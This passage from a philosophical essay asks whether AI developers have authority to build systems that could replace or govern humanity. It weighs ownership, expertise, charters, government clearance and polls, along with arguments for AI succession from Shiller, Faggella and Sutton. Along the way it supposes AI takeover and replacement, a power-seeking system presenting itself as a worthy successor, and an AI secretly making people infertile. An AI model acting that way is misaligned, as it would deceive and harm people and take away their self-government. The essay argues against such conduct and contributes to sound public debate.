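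In his second essay, published on November 30, Amodei asked for legislation that would require companies to assess the risks of their models and submit to testing, audits and evaluators inside their offices. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, add that companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and that the government could block training or releases. Amodei still opposed a full pause because he considered it infeasible and believed that authoritarian states must not build AI first. He said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible. The company had delayed the initial training of its next model by six weeks.

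In OpenAI's call for limits on superintelligence, published the same day, Altman and Brockman proposed that companies show they have sufficient safeguards before passing each new level of capability. But OpenAI also praised commercial competition for driving progress and preventing a concentration of power, and it is hard to keep those benefits while limiting what competitors may build. Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on education technology, called OpenAI's principles a fancy way of saying there are no limits. Hassabis endorsed British prime minister Andy Burnham's call for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, said that week that there was "no path forward without regulation".

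*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that people outside Anthropic received Amodei's proposals coolly. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called them "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies can afford and small ones can't. A law could exempt small models, but VandeHei and Allen point out that safety advocates worry about those too, especially if anyone can download and modify them.

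In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) had criticized the September essay from the opposite direction. He believed Amodei was sincere but noted that all the proposals would benefit Anthropic, which was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. He also argued that supervisors inside banks are effective only because the government requires them. He expected AI evaluators without that backing to resemble Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop fraud at its client Enron. The November proposals partly answer this, since they would legally require evaluators. A rule that benefits Anthropic may still protect the public, provided it also binds Anthropic when obeying is expensive.

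Companies can't easily solve the problem by signing a contract with each other. American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce, and Felstead warns that a court might treat a joint pause as illegal without considering its purpose. If Congress required the companies to stop at certain levels of capability, most of that difficulty would disappear, because companies don't conspire by obeying a law. But VandeHei and Allen found no new laws eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, so the most optimistic company could still go ahead without the others.

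## Whether building AI or understanding it best gives authority

The companies' leaders decide what to release, with no law to stop them, but some admit that nobody chose them for this. Altman came close to admitting it in 2016, with the question about "these fuckers" that Truthdig quotes. In November 2025, Anderson Cooper of the CBS program *60 Minutes* asked Amodei who had elected him and Altman. Amodei replied, "No one. Honestly, no one" (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’*). In the same interview he called AI "an experiment" (CBS News, *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*). Three months later he told the investor Nikhil Kamath that power had concentrated "almost overnight, almost by accident", and that there was "a certain randomness" in who ended up leading these companies (Fortune, 2026).

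Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in a speech he published as *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (2025) that the rest of the world "will surely want—and deserves—a vote over this".

Amodei was arguing for regulation when he said this, and a developer can easily admit that nobody elected it and still go on making the decisions. But people can have authority without being elected, as judges and parents do. Developers might claim authority because they made the technology, understand it best, have someone's permission, or have public support.

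### The maker's claim

The best-known support for the maker's claim comes from John Locke's *Second Treatise of Government* (1689). Locke argued that people own their labor, so when they mix it with something that belongs to nobody, by gathering acorns or clearing a field, that thing becomes theirs. An AI company can similarly argue that its system exists only because it hired the engineers, bought the chips and took the financial risk. On this view, a company that has spent billions of dollars building a system shouldn't need permission to switch it on, just as a novelist doesn't need permission to publish or burn a manuscript.

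A company's ownership of its AI models is open to some dispute. It trained them on other people's writing, which Truthdig calls "our collective intellectual property". Clark describes the technology as "more akin to something grown than something made". But farmers own what they grow, and a company could pay the writers, so neither point permanently defeats the claim of ownership.

The claim fails even if the company owns every part of the system, because owning a thing gives nobody a right over other people's lives. Nozick, one of the strongest modern defenders of property rights, wrote that he could leave his knife where he liked, "but not in your chest". Locke thought labor gives a person title to natural resources only where "enough, and as good" remains for others, and an AI system that took the world's land and energy would leave them nothing. Owning the system therefore doesn't entitle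 the board in version B to endanger other people's lives, or the board in version C to give the system other people's power to govern themselves, which the board never owned.

Parents may look like a counterexample. They have children without asking others for permission, even though any child might grow up to be a murderer or a dictator, and each generation eventually replaces the one before. Someone who regards AI systems as humanity's offspring, as Sutton encourages people to do, could ask why AI developers need permission when parents don't.

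But children join humanity. They arrive helpless, grow up under laws that other people made, and end up with one vote each. Having a child doesn't prevent anyone else from having one. Each child poses only a tiny risk to the neighbors, whose own children pose a similar risk in return. If a couple knew that their baby had a 10% chance of carrying a disease that would kill everyone, few people would consider the decision theirs alone. There is also a special reason to leave the choice to parents, which is that a government can prevent births only by controlling people's bodies, whereas it can stop a training run by shutting down a data center.

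Locke also considered parents, because Robert Filmer had defended the absolute power of kings by comparing it to a father's power over the children he begets. In the *First Treatise*, Locke challenged any father who considered himself his child's maker to list the body parts he had made and explain what they do. AI developers would struggle with a similar test, since Clark says they are growing systems "that we do not fully understand". Locke did accept that parents have authority over young children, but only for the children's good and until they grow up, and this authority doesn't extend to other people.

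### The expert's claim

Some decisions, such as how to land a plane, are better left to experts than put to a vote. Plato made a similar point in the *Republic*, where sailors fight over the helm of a ship and dismiss the one man who can navigate as a useless stargazer. Decisions about advanced AI seem to need experts more than most do. The people who train the strongest models see how they fail before anyone else does, most voters and legislators can't follow the technical arguments, and a mistake could be impossible to undo. If the experts are also well-meaning, letting people who don't understand AI overrule them might get everyone killed.

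The philosopher David Estlund accepts that some people know better than others how to govern, but denies that this entitles them to rule. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), he suggests a reply to anyone who claims that it does: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A neighbor who understands nutrition may be right about what someone should eat, but has no authority to decide it for them. Estlund holds that political authority needs a justification that all reasonable people could accept, and reasonable people disagree about who is wise. He still gives weight to knowledge, and defends democracy partly because he thinks it makes better decisions than choosing at random would.

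Estlund also describes a case that could help the developers. After a plane crash, a flight attendant orders a passenger to help with the injured. The passenger never agreed to obey, but refusing would be wrong, and Estlund argues that the refusal therefore has no force. A developer might say the same about people who refuse to let it release a system that would cure their neighbors, but it would have to show that everyone has a duty to accept the release. An uninjured passenger plausibly has a duty to carry bandages. But hardly anyone believes in the far more demanding duty to accept a 10% risk of death, for oneself and one's children, so that others can have better medicine.

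Joseph Raz's *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) is more favorable to experts. On his account, someone normally has authority over people if following that person's instructions would help them act on the reasons that already apply to them better than relying on their own judgment would. A patient who wants to recover has reason to follow a pharmacist's instructions about which pills not to combine. The authority covers only matters where following the instructions helps, so the pharmacist has no authority over whom the patient marries.

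By this test, users should probably defer to a developer that warns them not to give a new model access to their bank accounts. It is harder to say whom they should follow on the risk of extinction, because well-informed people's estimates range from almost zero to 90%. Raz also requires that an authority's directives reflect the reasons of the people who must follow them. An executive whose wealth depends on releasing the model has an incentive to consider other reasons.

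Raz adds that on some matters it is more important to decide for oneself than to decide correctly. Choosing a spouse is a plausible case, and whether humanity should hand its future to machines may be another, though humanity would have to decide that together. Developers have no special training for making that decision. An engineer can calculate how likely a dam is to burst, but the calculation doesn't settle whether a town should flood the valley where its people live. AI researchers can investigate whether a model hides its abilities, but whether people should merge with machines or make way for them depends on what is worth preserving. That is also a matter for everyone else, including parents, historians and priests. Clark recommended spending less time persuading people of the industry's views and more time listening to labor groups, social groups and religious leaders.

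Version C is harder for this reply to answer. If the aligned system would judge better than people on nearly everything, including values, it might have authority over much of human life under Raz's test. But that authority would last only as long as following the system actually helped people, and they would need some way to notice if it stopped helping. The test therefore doesn't support an irrevocable appointment. It also doesn't give authority to the five directors, who are experts in building the system rather than in governing the world.

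### Permission from charters and customers

Developers could also argue that others have given them permission to act. OpenAI's 2018 charter says the company's "primary fiduciary duty" is to humanity. A fiduciary manages something on another person's behalf, as a trustee manages an orphan's inheritance. Running a company this way would be better than owing duties only to shareholders.

But a will or a court appoints the orphan's trustee, while OpenAI appointed itself. A charter can commit a company to protecting people without giving it any power over them, and the commitment may not protect them very well. In its charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a careful rival that was close to building AGI and to help it instead. According to an account quoted in *OpenAI #16*, a post by Mowshowitz, Amodei put this clause at the top of a list of safety demands while he still worked at OpenAI,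 and Altman agreed. Amodei then discovered that the company's deal with Microsoft let Microsoft block any merger, and concluded that "eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed". Amodei now runs a competitor, so this is one side of a quarrel. Even so, a few executives and an investor were settling the terms, and nobody represented humanity, the supposed beneficiary.

About 300,000 businesses were using Anthropic's model Claude in late 2025, according to CBS News. Most did so by choice, and their money pays for the next model. A company could reasonably take this as approval of its product.

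However, someone who pays for help with spreadsheets has not agreed to human extinction, and can't agree to it for a neighbor who has never used AI. Many customers don't even approve of AI. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that Americans are using AI more while their opinion of it worsens. In a Glassdoor survey that Truthdig cites, the share of US employees with a favorable view of AI fell from 81% in 2019 to 43%. People may use AI despite disliking it because their employer expects it or their competitors have it. Canceling one subscription wouldn't stop a company, so even a customer who wants the whole industry to close has little reason to give up a useful tool.

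### What US government clearance authorizes

An elected government can give a company more authority than a charter or a customer can. It answers to voters and can hear secret evidence, and in 2026 the US government showed that it could keep a frontier model off the market. If the government examines a system and allows its release, the company can say that the people's representatives had a chance to object.

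Such reviews have little legal basis. *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), which President Trump signed on June 2, told several agencies to create a classified test of AI models' "advanced cyber capabilities". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing a covered model to other "trusted partners", which the government helps to select. The order also states that nothing in the section describing this process authorizes mandatory licensing or clearance before release.

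Those rules concern hacking. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) contrasts the order with an earlier one that President Biden signed and Trump revoked. It describes a shift from AI safety, including alignment with human values, toward protection from threats such as cyberattacks. It also warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part or if 30 days is too short to find the risks.

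Participation soon looked less voluntary. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its Mythos and Fable models. Two weeks later, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, which Altman called "bad news". On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that together these steps amount to licensing without clear authority from Congress. The center is a liberal think tank critical of the administration, but the events it describes are hard to explain if companies feel free to refuse.

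Outsiders cannot easily tell what the government's approval means. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* objects that the June withdrawal followed no formal test or agreed threshold for danger. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the administration had finalized its framework in August but hadn't published it. In October it was still unclear which models the framework covered, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the White House then declined to hand over key documents, despite an agreement with a nonprofit that had sued for them.

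If the framework were public and officials had tested and cleared the system in version B, they would have judged only whether it could help hackers. The order doesn't require them to consider whether AI should replace people or govern them permanently, so their clearance wouldn't approve a plan for either, even if the company had mentioned one. The review also comes shortly before release, so it may miss a danger that arises while the company is training the system or using it internally.

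A broader review would help, but it still couldn't authorize replacement. Governments hold power on behalf of their citizens, and it is hard to see how that could include the power to end their lives or their self-government for good. Just Security notes that the order cites no statute that could support compulsory licensing. Congress could pass such a statute, which would make the checks on developers much stronger, but American lawmakers still couldn't consent on behalf of people in other countries.

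### Whether the public already supports AI development

David Hume's objection to Locke's account of tacit consent also applies to the the argument that the public has perhaps consented to AI development, since people have heard the warnings for years and most keep electing governments that allow it. Locke thought that even someone who merely travels on a country's roads tacitly consents to its laws. Hume replied in 1748 that this was like telling a man carried onto a ship in his sleep that he consented to the captain's authority by staying aboard, when his only alternative was to jump into the sea. People who object to superintelligence have even less choice, because they have no way to leave.

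Surveys are a better guide to public opinion than silence, and they don't show the support that developers would need. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on AI, surveyed 2,000 US adults between September 29 and October 5, 2025, for *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI*. Only 5% supported the current path of unregulated development, while 73% wanted robust regulation and 64% thought superintelligence should not be developed until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. A majority still expected someone to develop superhuman AI, according to the institute's analysis, so some of the public's silence may be resignation.

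The institute's president, Max Tegmark, concluded that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That overstates the result, because people who don't choose the status quo may be unsure or may want quick development with a few more rules.

The institute published the survey alongside an open statement that month. The statement called for a "prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is both "broad scientific consensus" that it will be done safely and controllably and, as the institute's newsletter quotes it, "strong public buy-in". The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, reported that more than 50,000 people had signed, including five Nobel laureates and public figures from the left and the right. Signers are self-selected, so the total doesn't measure public opinion. But the statement is unusual in treating public agreement as a separate condition,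 which means that developers who had proved their system safe would still need the public's agreement.

Public opposition has limits too. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* describes a June 2026 survey that asked 1,007 likely US voters to choose between pairs of policies. They preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%, and to a ban on more powerful systems by 66% to 21%. They preferred a temporary ban to no rules at all by 63% to 17%. On these figures, most voters would let AI development continue under rules, whereas Truthdig predicts that the public would probably vote to end it if given the chance. The AI Policy Institute also favors regulation and recruited its respondents from opt-in online panels, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the order of preference.

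Polls by organizations that aren't campaigning on the issue show similar attitudes. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked a nationally representative sample of 1,330 US adult citizens about AI's effect on the country over the next decade. Only 17% expected it to be positive and 42% negative, while 65% said the government had done "too little" to regulate AI. Gallup (2026) found that attitudes had become less favorable after two years of improvement, especially among young adults. According to Public Citizen (2026), an advocacy group, a December 2025 Fox News poll found that eight in ten voters favored a careful approach to developing AI. Fox News also reported in its headline that voters didn't know who should steer.

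None of these figures measures support for replacement, and all of them come from the United States. Opinions also change, and respondents may have thought about superintelligence for less than a minute. These are good reasons not to treat a poll as a referendum, and they apply equally to a future poll in which 60% favor a release.

### A say for everyone affected

Each of these claims would let some people decide for others who had no part in the choice. Many democratic theorists start instead from the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. For example, if a factory upstream can poison a village's water, it seems wrong that only the factory's town can vote on whether to allow it. Robert Dahl defended a version of the principle in *After the Revolution?* (1970).

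The principle is too broad. Nozick imagined four men who propose to the same woman. Her answer will affect all four deeply, but nobody thinks that the five of them should vote on whom she marries. The suitors have no right to marry her, so she takes nothing from them by refusing. Replacement would take people's lives or their share in governing themselves, which they do have a right to. A narrower principle, that people should have a say when a decision could take away something they have a right to, gives the suitors no vote and still covers all three versions of the board's decision.

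It can also be hard to say whom a decision affects, since that may depend on what the group decides. Robert Goodin argued in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) that everyone whom any possible decision might affect should therefore have a say, which for most important questions means nearly the whole world. Critics find this absurd for a national budget, but it fits the case of AI that might replace humanity, because everyone is in danger.

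Future generations are harder to represent, because they can't vote and nobody knows how many of them there will be. Supporters of succession might add that future AI minds also have a stake in whether anyone creates them. Living people can try to take such interests into account, but giving the new minds votes would be a mistake, because a company could create a majority for itself by copying a program.

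Giving people a say also requires a procedure. The New Atlantis' *Sam Altman Doesn’t Want To Be Your AI King* quotes a later interview in which Altman said that "society should" decide, and suggested that representatives of major governments and trusted international institutions write a document setting out what AI systems should and shouldn't do. This would be much better than leaving the decision to five directors. But many governments don't represent their people, and a large country might expect more influence than a small one. National referendums or randomly selected citizens' assemblies could address some of these problems, though no existing body could bind every country to the result. For the reasons Hansson gave, having a say doesn't mean having a veto, so the procedure would also have to settle how large a majority is enough and how to protect the people who lose.

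A ban on superintelligence would affect everyone too. Someone with a fatal disease could lose her best hope of a cure, and she might fairly ask who authorized the ban. She has as strong a claim as anyone to take part in the decision. But taking part wouldn't entitle her, or a company acting in her name, to expose everyone else to a lethal risk they had refused.

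## Whether a better successor would make permission unnecessary

Developers with no authority to decide for everyone else might argue that they don't need it because the result would be so good. If AI systems would lead far better lives than people do, it may seem selfish to keep the planet for humans just because most humans would vote to keep it.

### Shiller's case for artificial replacement

The main academic version of this argument is Derek Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, which the journal *Bioethics* published in 2017. Shiller concludes that humanity should engineer its own extinction and leave the planet's resources to artificial creatures. A developer who wanted to act on this alone would have to add a final premise. The full argument would then be:

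1. People will be able to create artificial minds whose lives are much better than human lives.
2. The land, energy and raw materials that now support people could support those minds more efficiently.
3. People should greatly improve the well-being of future generations when it costs them comparatively little, even if doing so changes who will exist.
4. Humanity could die out at comparatively little cost to anyone now alive.
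5. So humanity should give way to artificial creatures.
6. If humanity should give way, anyone who is able to bring this about may do so without permission.

Shiller doesn't argue for the sixth step. He writes that his proposal does not justify forcing replacement on living people against their wishes, and he wouldn't bar anyone from having children. He also leaves open whether humanity would do wrong by continuing to exist. The board in version A therefore can't cite him in its defense, though it could use his reasons for thinking the outcome would be good.

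Those reasons begin with evolution, which favored traits that helped human ancestors survive, whether or not the traits made them happy. As a result, people age, crave things they can't have and treat one another cruelly. Shiller assumes that engineers will be able to leave these failings out of artificial minds while giving them consciousness, love and a sense of beauty. If some hardship makes life more meaningful, engineers could include the right amount, which human lives are unlikely to contain by chance. Shiller also considers improving people instead, but he expects this to be harder than creating artificial minds, and improved people would still need farmland.

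His principle about future generations has some intuitive support. Most people think it would be wrong to ruin the climate for profit. But a different climate policy would change who meets whom and when they have children, so most of the people who suffered under the harmful policy would never have existed without it, and they can't complain that it made them worse off. The duty not to ruin the climate therefore seems to concern how well future people live, whoever they turn out to be. Shiller argues that if it is wrong to choose a much worse future for a small gain, there is a similar reason to choose a much better one even if it requires a small sacrifice.

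One reply is that people owe something to whoever comes after them, but have no duty to bring the happiest possible beings into existence. The philosopher Jan Narveson took roughly this view. On this view, a couple expecting a baby should look after its health, but they needn't give up parenthood in favor of a couple whose baby would be happier. A difficult case for this view is a woman who could conceive a seriously ill child now or a healthy one in two months. Most people think she should wait, even though she would then have a different child.

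So Shiller's principle has some force, but it is a reason for people to choose differently, not for someone else to choose for them. The same is true of a principle he borrows from the philosopher Julian Savulescu, that parents should select the child likely to have the best life. That principle is advice to parents, and it doesn't imply that a fertility clinic may overrule them.

### What would count as a worthy successor

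Dan Faggella's "worthy successor" is the popular version of the argument. Sutner, in *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans*, quotes Faggella's written definition of an entity that surpasses all of humanity in capability, intelligence and ability to survive, and "(subsequently)" in moral value. The bracketed word suggests that moral value follows from the other qualities, but it is hard to see why it would. A machine could outthink everyone and last for a billion years without feeling anything, and a galaxy full of such machines would contain no happiness.

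Faggella also looks for consciousness in a successor, and for what he calls autopoiesis, the ability to keep evolving and having new kinds of experience. The most important condition, consciousness, appears in the title of his interview with the cosmologist Martin Rees, *If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside*. But no accepted test can show whether a machine is conscious. Shiller himself calls it "a very reasonable stance" to doubt that people could ever know they had created an artificial mind.

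According to an article that the Center for Genetics and Society republished in part, Faggella also proposes that the AI should be so powerful and wise that "you would gladly prefer" it, rather than humanity, to determine the future path of life. Whether an AI passes this test depends on who "you" are. If everyone who would lose their place has to prefer the AI, then consent is part of what makes a successor worthy, and no board could approve one by itself. But if only the builders have to prefer it, they could approve their own system even if nearly everyone else was horrified.

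The philosopher Joe Carlsmith offers an alternative in another of Faggella's interviews, *A Wiser, AI-Powered Civilization is the “Successor”*. His successor is a wiser civilization in which AI systems are tools that help people think more clearly and find out what is good. Someone can therefore agree that the future should be much better than the present without concluding that AI has to replace humanity.

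Faggella's hopes also weaken the argument from scarce resources. He told Sutner's podcast that a posthuman intelligence could "go populate galaxies". The Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light, and this galaxy alone has billions of other stars. If successors could live in space, they would give up almost nothing by leaving one planet to humans. Shiller's argument is stronger if artificial minds have to stay on Earth, where people and data centers might compete for land.

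### Sutton's argument that succession is inevitable

Richard Sutton doesn't need to show that AI lives would be better, because he argues that succession will happen anyway. He told Patel that no government or organization represents humanity as a whole, and that people don't agree about how the world should be run. He expected researchers to eventually figure out how intelligence works, then continue past the human level to superintelligence. Over time, he argued, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power. He concluded that either AI or people enhanced by AI will take over.

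Patel accepted all four steps, but at least two of them are open to doubt. Governments can forbid a technology without agreeing on how to run the world, especially if only a few companies can afford to build it. Intelligence also doesn't always bring power. The cleverest people seldom rule, and prisoners can be smarter than their guards. A system vastly smarter than any human might be harder to contain, so Sutton's conclusion is a reasonable but uncertain forecast.

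Even if AI were certain to replace humanity eventually, that would not give anyone permission to make it happen. Everyone now alive will eventually die, and this doesn't entitle anyone to kill them. If succession were bound to happen in 500 years, a company that caused it now would still deprive people of those 500 years. And if it is going to happen whatever anyone does, the company loses little by waiting for permission.

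Sutton's argument makes more sense as advice on living with something nobody can prevent. A person who accepts that her children will outlive her can put her effort into raising them well. Sutton also finds it "kind of aggressive" for anyone to insist that the future go the way they want, since other people want something else and conflict follows. That is a good objection to a small group imposing its idea of the future, and it applies to a company that imposed succession.

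Patel replied that people should ask what kind of change they are getting. A Russian who was tired of the tsar would still have wanted to know whether the coming change would be like the Industrial Revolution or the Bolshevik Revolution. Patel also thought that calling AIs humanity's offspring settled little, because people would be alarmed to learn that their human descendants would be Nazis. Sutton had already granted that succession could go well or badly. If so, the people who build the systems still have choices and can't attribute all of the results to fate.

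Developers who call AI unstoppable are partly predicting their own behavior. The employee who told Teslo that superintelligence was something "we cannot stop at this point" was helping to build it. His resignation alone may not stop it, but an industry can't excuse what it is doing by predicting that it will continue.

In *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, Shapiro (2026) says he used to believe that machines would succeed humanity. He still expects them to surpass people at nearly everything, but argues that this shows only that they could replace people, not that they will or should. One reason he gives is that nobody would invest in a replacement for humanity. This is not very reassuring, because investors could fund a profitable product that replaced people as a side effect, a possibility Shapiro also raises.

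### Going extinct and being extinct

In the book *Human Extinction* (2023), Émile Torres distinguishes going extinct, the process by which humanity ends, from being extinct, the condition of the world afterwards. Some people hold what Torres calls an equivalence view, that extinction is bad only if the process is bad, for example because it involves suffering or early death. On a further-loss view, the absence of humans afterwards is also bad, perhaps because nobody would be left to enjoy life or continue humanity's work.

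Worthy successors might make up for some of the further loss. They could enjoy life, study mathematics and remember human history. But they couldn't compensate the people who went through the extinction. If the board in version A kills a farmer, a happier being's use of her land doesn't give her back her life. Shiller's case for a better world is mainly about the state of the world once humanity is extinct, and someone could agree with all of it and still refuse to let a company drive humanity extinct.

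The philosopher Peter Singer thinks animals with no sense of their own future may be replaceable in this way, so that painlessly killing one and creating another equally happy one might leave nothing to regret. He doesn't think this applies to beings who have plans and want to go on living, which includes almost all humans and presumably the successors too.

A strict utilitarian, who judges acts by the total well-being they produce, could say that the successors' happiness outweighs the victims' loss. In *The World Destruction Argument*, Simon Knutsson pointed out that traditional utilitarianism seems to imply that it would be right to kill everyone if happier beings would take their place. Those beings could also be humans created in a laboratory, so the same reasoning would apply without AI. Some utilitarians may accept this implication, while others would say that nobody could trust such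 a plan to work. Most people would see the implication as a reason to reject the theory, or at least to limit what it permits.

Shiller's own principle also rules out a massacre, because it applies only when living people would lose comparatively little. He pictures humanity dying out over generations in relative comfort.

### Whether preferring humans is a prejudice

In Vox, Sigal Samuel challenges the idea that AIs could be more valuable than people. She asks "more valuable to whom?" and argues that value is always value to someone, and that "we're valuable to us". On this view, there is no neutral standpoint from which humanity ranks below AIs and so should step aside for them.

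A successionist can reply that the lives of conscious AIs would be valuable to those AIs, and Samuel's point doesn't refute this. People can have reasons to care about what is good for others, as they do when they help strangers. But billions of people would lose what they already have if AIs replaced them, while an AI that hasn't been built loses nothing if it is never built. If "better" means better for someone, a successionist has to explain why the interests of beings who may never exist should outweigh the lives of people who already do.

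Larry Page's reported charge of speciesism uses a term from the debate about animals. Singer, who popularized the term, compares ignoring an animal's pain because of its species to ignoring a person's pain because of their race. Shiller likewise lists attachment to one's own species as a bias, alongside attachment to one's own race and sex. If two beings can suffer equally, it does seem arbitrary to care only about the biological one.

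Bernard Williams gave the best-known defense of partiality toward humans in *The Human Prejudice*, an essay published in 2006, after his death. Like Samuel, he denied that there was any cosmic point of view from which humans could matter or not. He thought people are right to treat someone's being human as a reason to help them, whereas racists usually feel they need to invent further reasons, such as claims about intelligence. He also imagined fair-minded and benevolent aliens who decide, after careful study, that it would be best to remove humanity. He thought it would be appropriate to ask "Which side are you on?" of someone who felt obliged to help them.

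Singer answered that people ask this question in wars and ethnic conflicts, often to silence anyone with moral doubts. The objection is fair, since the same words could rally one race against another. Partiality needs limits. A father may feed his own daughter before other children, but he may not steal another child's kidney for her. Similarly, humans may put their own survival ahead of creating new minds, but this wouldn't entitle them to torture conscious AIs that already existed, or to destroy them for convenience.

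People can object to replacement without Williams's argument, however. Someone who gave human and artificial minds equal weight would still need a very strong reason to kill one to make room for another. The charge of speciesism shows at most that humans shouldn't count for more. Even if most people are prejudiced against machines, they keep their right to live and to take part in their own government. Page therefore had no right to decide for Musk, even if he was correct about Musk's attitude.

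### Recognizing a worthy successor

Even if Shiller is right that a world of happy artificial minds would be better than a human one, a board that wanted to act alone would have to know that its own system would produce that world. It might mistake an unfeeling system for a conscious one, or a miserable system for a happy one, and a system that sought power would have a reason to seem like a worthy successor.

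The size of the imagined benefit can make this uncertainty seem unimportant. Suppose the five board members think a worthy successor's future would be worth ten times as much as humanity's, and an unworthy one's would be worth nothing. If *p* is the probability that their system is worthy, replacement has the higher expected value whenever

*p* × 10 > 1

which means any probability above 10%. If they think a worthy successor is worth a thousand times as much, a probability above 0.1% is enough. As with Pascal's wager, the more wonderful the successor they imagine, the less evidence they need before ending humanity.

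The calculation also leaves out the option of waiting. If the successor's civilization might last a billion years, a century of further study would take one ten-millionth of that time. So even people who care only about the total value of the future should want to be very sure before doing something irreversible.

Developers may also be poor judges of their own systems. *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, an essay by Jan Kulveit, argues that people close to the development of advanced AI are under strong psychological pressure because they are building something they think might end humanity. This pressure draws them to stories in which they are heroes and the future will be good. Successionism is one such story, though Kulveit considers it less common than others, such as the belief that it is better for the good guys to build AI first. A developer's confidence in a successor is therefore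 less reliable as evidence, though this doesn't show that successionism is false, since people can hold a true belief because it comforts them.

The board must also assume that being right is enough to justify acting without permission. Slavery gives defenders of unilateral action a powerful example. Majorities have often denied that other beings matter, and nobody who freed a slave needed the slaveholders' permission. Defenders could argue that if humans refuse to make way for better minds out of prejudice, their refusal shouldn't count either.

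The main difference is that slaveholders had no right to what they lost. Abolition took away their power over other people, but replacement would take away people's own lives or their share in governing themselves. Enslaved people were also already suffering, whereas the successors would have no claim to rescue before someone created them. If a company had already built conscious AIs and was mistreating them, an employee might be justified in freeing them without a vote. But freeing them wouldn't require ending humanity or putting the AIs in charge of it.

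### If people simply had fewer children

Shiller's argument is strongest when nobody dies early. He suggests that each generation could be much smaller than the one before, until humanity dies out. If every generation were half the size of the last, eight billion people would dwindle to about one person after 33 generations, or roughly a thousand years. Shiller thinks the last humans need not be lonely, because they would have their artificial descendants for company.

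Danaher argues in *Why we should create artificial offspring* that such descendants could make human lives more meaningful, partly by providing a "collective afterlife", in which human-like lives continue after the people now alive have died. A scientist might find her work more worthwhile if she expected someone to build on it in 500 years, even someone running on a computer. This benefit doesn't require humans to die out, but it could make a gradual end to humanity feel less like a loss.

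If people freely choose to have no children, it is hard to say who has a complaint. South Korean women already have fewer than one child each on average, and they don't wrong anyone by it. Someone who takes a further-loss view might think the end of humanity a tragedy, but wouldn't be entitled to force other people to have babies to prevent it. People who had no children would be deciding about their own families and leaving other families to do the same, not choosing extinction for humanity.

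The choice would have to be free, though. A board could also end humanity without any early deaths by releasing an AI system that secretly made everyone infertile. People would live out their natural lives, perhaps very comfortably, but the board would still have wronged them terribly by taking away a decision that belonged to them. Less obvious pressure could have a similar effect. In the slow decline that Kulveit and colleagues describe, birth rates might fall because people had lost power and couples who wanted children could no longer afford them.

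People who wanted humanity to continue would also need somewhere to live and some say over what happened there. Shiller suggests that a token number of humans could remain in small communities, for the sake of diversity. If AI systems decided how many people to keep and how much land to give them, those people would permanently lose control of their future, long before the last human died. They could reasonably object even if their neighbors were happy to have no children.

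The voluntary version depends on billions of people making the same choice for generations, so a company can't bring it about by itself. The company could create artificial offspring and let people decide how they felt about them. If most people kept having children of their own, a board that respected their choice would have to accept that humanity would not be replaced.

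## How AI succession compares with past unauthorized technologies

Inventors have rarely waited for the public to agree. Nobody voted for farming, the printing press or the factory, yet most people today are glad to have them. A company with an AI system able to replace humanity could argue that it doesn't need permission either, because new technology has never needed it.

### The argument from precedent

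The economist Tyler Cowen presents much of the case for this view in *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023). When printing began, nobody really knew what it would change. It made the scientific revolution possible, but it also contributed to religious wars and later spread the writings of Lenin and Hitler. Cowen thinks anyone redoing history would still take the press "in a heartbeat". If people had insisted on understanding the consequences first, they could never have agreed to printing.

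Another economist, Robin Hanson, argues in *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future* that if people in the past had foreseen the changes ahead, they would probably have voted against most of them. He thinks progress happened partly because they didn't foresee them. He worries about a public vote on AI because voters can now see enough of the future to be frightened.

Adam Thierer, a policy analyst, turns the idea into a rule he calls permissionless innovation. In *Does Permissionless Innovation Even Mean Anything* (2017), he says society should allow experiments with new technology unless someone makes a compelling case that an invention will do serious harm. He argues that people learn by trial and error and can deal with any problems later.

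Governments did restrict some earlier technologies. English printers needed official approval for most of the period before 1695, and a British railway company needed an act of Parliament before it could force landowners to sell. Those parliaments represented few people, so this permission was hardly democratic consent. Governments now license medicines, reactors and airliners. Samuel (2024), in *Objection 1*, adds that countries have negotiated treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, the few earlier inventions that she thinks could threaten humanity as a whole.

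Even when inventors introduced a technology without asking the public, they may have been wrong not to ask. Early factory owners employed small children with little legal objection, but that doesn't justify doing it again. Samuel also points out that inventors could hardly have consulted a whole society before mass communication existed, an excuse AI companies don't have.

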